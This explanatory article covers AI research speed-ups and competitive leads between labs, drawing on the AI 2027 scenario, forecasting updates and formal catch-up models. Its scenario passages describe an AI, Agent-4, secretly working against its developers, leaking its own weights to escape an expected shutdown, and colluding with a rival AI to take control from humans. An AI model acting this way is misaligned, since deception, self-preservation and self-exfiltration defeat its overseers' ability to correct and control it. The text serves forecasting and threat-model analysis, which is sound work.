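OpenBrain uses its best models mainly to speed up its own research. The scenario measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its methods as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. Only about half of AI progress comes from better methods, and the rest comes from more compute, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times faster.

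| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5 | About six months behind |
| January 2027 | 3 | – |
| March 2027 | 4 | Has a stolen copy of OpenBrain's Agent-2 |
| June 2027 | 10 | – |
| August 2027 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 | Two months behind |

Research speeds up much less than the AI workforce grows, because experiments need chips. In the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders in March 2027, each working at 30 times human speed, but its methods improve only four times as fast as they would without AI.

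In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. Its leaders had hesitated over when to steal it, because OpenBrain would tighten its security afterwards and they might get only one chance. The theft helps DeepCent a great deal at first. In August it is two months behind OpenBrain, whereas in July the other American companies, which have stolen nothing, are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January. But DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and works at about half its pace. Once OpenBrain improves its security, DeepCent has to train its own models again.

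### How the gap decides the ending

In September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using it. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead.

In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. The gap grows to three months by November, and China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. The American president refuses because the United States is winning. But DeepCent stays in the race and has its own superhuman AI in 2028. The two countries' AIs, neither of which shares its makers' goals, agree to support each other against humans. By 2030 they control nearly everything, and almost everyone dies. So even in a scenario with extremely fast research, the leader never becomes the only one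 with a superhuman AI.

In the other ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a model whose reasoning people can read. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December the lead is gone. OpenBrain regains it because the government shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as DeepCent. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AIs speed up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. The AI Futures Project reasons that brilliant researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, but that this no longer works when AIs do all the research on both sides.

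Co-author Eli Lifland discussed this ending in *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. OpenBrain has a lead of only a few months, so it cannot test its safer AI thoroughly, and things turn out well partly by luck. The authors tried for a while to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, but could not make the necessary politics realistic.

A later variant, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), begins with three American companies only a month apart. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers copy it. DeepCent's progress then puts the United States behind China for the first time. Agent-4 later posts its own weights online, where any government with enough compute can use them. If an AI could do this, a developer would have to guard the weights against the AI as well as spies.

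### How the scenario compares with 2026

A scenario's early predictions can be compared with what happened, though the scenario itself is not evidence that events will go the way it describes. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the decisive advances, but thought the advances would probably come later. Lifland's median estimate for when an AI could do all the work of the best human coders was 2030.

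The AI Futures Project has revised its dates since *AI 2027*, both later and earlier. It now forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the AI 2027 scenario and found that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the predicted pace. It judged the predicted six-month Chinese lag about right. Epoch AI's index implied four months, but at that lag a Chinese company should already have had a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview, and apparently none did. The update found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the scenario. It also changed the forecasting model to include the time a company needs to train a new AI before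 better methods take effect. That made very fast takeoffs, and the sudden leads they would produce, less likely in the forecast.

### A small lead at high speed

Kokotajlo had made the underlying argument in a 2019 essay. He argued that one project could dominate the world even if takeoff lasted years, because the amount of progress in a lead matters more than its length in months. Many people had thought this could happen only if takeoff was very fast. If a 30-year lead in military technology would have been decisive in the twentieth century, a one-year lead could be decisive when technology advances 30 times as fast.

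The economist Robin Hanson replies that a leader rarely keeps its advances to itself for long, because rivals copy its products, hire its staff and read its publications. Other companies matched GPT-4 and o1 quickly, which supports his view.

But leaks would have to speed up along with research to keep the gap in ability from growing. If an idea takes two months to reach a rival and research runs 12 times faster, the leader makes two years' worth of progress in that time. Some kinds of copying probably would speed up; AI can already help people rebuild software from a finished program, for example. However, people would not change employers any faster, and a company whose AIs did most of the research would employ fewer people who could take its methods elsewhere.

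The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein consider when a first AGI that seeks power would end up alone. In their simplest model, the first AGI prepares an attack to disable its rivals, and the second prepares a defence. The first remains alone if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the first AGI wins even if the second follows with no lag. The length of takeoff makes no difference if it is the same for both AGIs.

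Faster research can still change the result by shortening the time needed to prepare an attack or a defence. Suppose the first AGI needs ten months to prepare an attack, and the second AGI arrives four months after the first and needs two months to prepare a defence. The second AGI is ready after six months and survives. If AI makes both preparations ten times faster but the lag between the two AGIs stays the same, the attack comes after one month, before the second AGI exists.

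Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several AGIs. If each AGI had a 10% chance of sharing human goals, a single one would probably be hostile, but a large group would probably include some allies. They concede that people could die as bystanders if the AGIs fought. Allies are also less likely if the AGIs share flaws, because then they might all be hostile.

### Catch-up time

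A leader that wants to stop for safety work needs to know how long it can do so and stay ahead (its catch-up time). Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates this for a leading country and a follower. The follower does its own research at speed *h*. It also learns from the leader, closing a fraction δ of the gap in ability, *G*, each month. If research speeds are constant, the catch-up time is

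ln(1 + δ*G*/*h*) / δ months.

Catching up takes longer than the lag if the follower was keeping pace partly by learning from the leader. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy, until it advances only through its own research. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. If a follower six months behind has the leader's compute and copies nothing, it needs only 4.4 months, because its compute keeps growing.

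Gan calculated the 81% by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgement of a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. Nobody has measured the share itself. In the version with constant speeds, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would give a share of 94%, and an eight-month lag would give 58%.

Better security and export controls lengthen the catch-up time, but not by much. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

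The catch-up time also shrinks while both countries observe a pause, because they keep adding chips. Two years into the pause, the same follower could secretly restart and catch up in 5.7 months, so inspectors would have to detect cheating faster as the pause went on.

In this model, how much a pause reduces the danger depends heavily on what the first country does with its finished AI, which surpasses human scientists in every field. After a 24-month joint pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if that AI ends the danger from the other country's project, and 79% if the other country goes on to finish its own AI. Nearly all the benefit of the pause therefore comes from the assumption that the leader can stop its follower.

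### When the leader pulls away

A simplified version of Gan's model, with illustrative numbers, shows when faster research widens the gap. The leader gains *g* units of ability a month, where *g* is 1 at today's pace, and the follower gains *h* from its own research. The follower also copies a fraction δ of the gap *G* each month. The gap stops changing when this copying offsets the leader's faster research, so δ*G* = *g* − *h*. The steady gap is therefore (*g* − *h*)/δ, and dividing it by *g* gives the lag in months.

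| | *g* | *h* | δ | Gap in ability | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 units | 4 months | 5.1 months |
| Both research speeds triple | 3 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 12 units | 4 months | 5.1 months |
| Only the leader's speed triples | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 24 units | 8 months | 16.1 months |
| Both research speeds and copying triple | 3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 4 units | 1.3 months | 1.7 months |

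The second row is Kokotajlo's case. The lag is still four months, but the leader is three times as far ahead in ability. In the third row the leader pulls away on both measures and could stop for more than a year before anyone caught up. The last row is closest to Hanson's view, because copying speeds up as much as research. The gap in ability is no larger than today, and the lag is less than two months.

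At these constant speeds, the gap eventually stops growing, because a bigger gap gives the follower more to copy. It would keep growing if the leader's speed kept rising, as OpenBrain's does. With δ at 0.1, the gap takes about seven months to move halfway to its new level after a change in speed, so a short burst of faster research would widen it by less than the table shows.

### Open and divided research

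Sharing can also affect whether research speeds up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes this with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. It compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. The effect of each improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

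A group of companies can have a reproduction number above 1 even if each company's own number is below 1. Suppose two companies each have a number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each would gain another 0.4 from the other's. If they work separately, the effect of any improvement fades, but if they share their improvements, the pair's number is 1.1 and improvements build on each other.

Open research could therefore speed up progress and keep the companies close together. In a divided network, progress might never take off, or it might take off in only one company, which would then pull away. Leaks, theft and distillation count as connections in such a network, so they could speed up the whole field as well as help one follower. Burtsev gives no measured value of the reproduction number for any real company.

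Two limits in the model would slow a runaway leader. First, progress within one approach eventually becomes so hard that the reproduction number falls below 1 again, which would give followers time to catch up. Second, each generation takes time to build. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and three months per generation, the effect of an improvement cannot double faster than about every five months, however many chips the company has. Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models would lengthen that cycle.

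### How much AI speeds up research now

Estimates of the current speed-up differ widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* brings several together:

- METR found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.
- Anthropic's staff put their coding speed-up at 4 on average in April 2026, compared with 1.25 seven months earlier.
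- The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all the human work in AI research, not just coding.
- Kokotajlo's own estimate for coding is 2.

Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but the rise in Anthropic's figure is informative unless that bias grew too. Kokotajlo assumes that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of about 20. Going from 2 to 20 means raising that part from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. On these assumptions, an automated coder would arrive in roughly spring 2028.

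Most of these estimates cover only coding, and the tasks that AI cannot do limit the overall gain. If AI did half of all research work instantly and the rest took people as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish would reduce the gain further. The present speed-up is therefore probably far below the tenfold or more that makes OpenBrain's lead so valuable.

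Several companies probably benefit at the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their own coding agents, although the estimates above don't show which of them has gained most. They also offer these agents to customers, who get some of the benefit. This looks more like the case in which both research speeds rise than the one in which only the leader's does.

That could change if one company kept its best research model to itself. In AI 2027, OpenBrain does this with Agent-2, and in reality Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. The more such a model sped up research, the more each month of delay in releasing it would extend the company's lead.

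Even if all companies had equally good models, a company with more chips could pull ahead by running more AI researchers and more experiments. The largest American companies all have enormous data centres, so automation alone might not separate them by much. Chinese companies have far fewer advanced chips and would find it harder to keep up.
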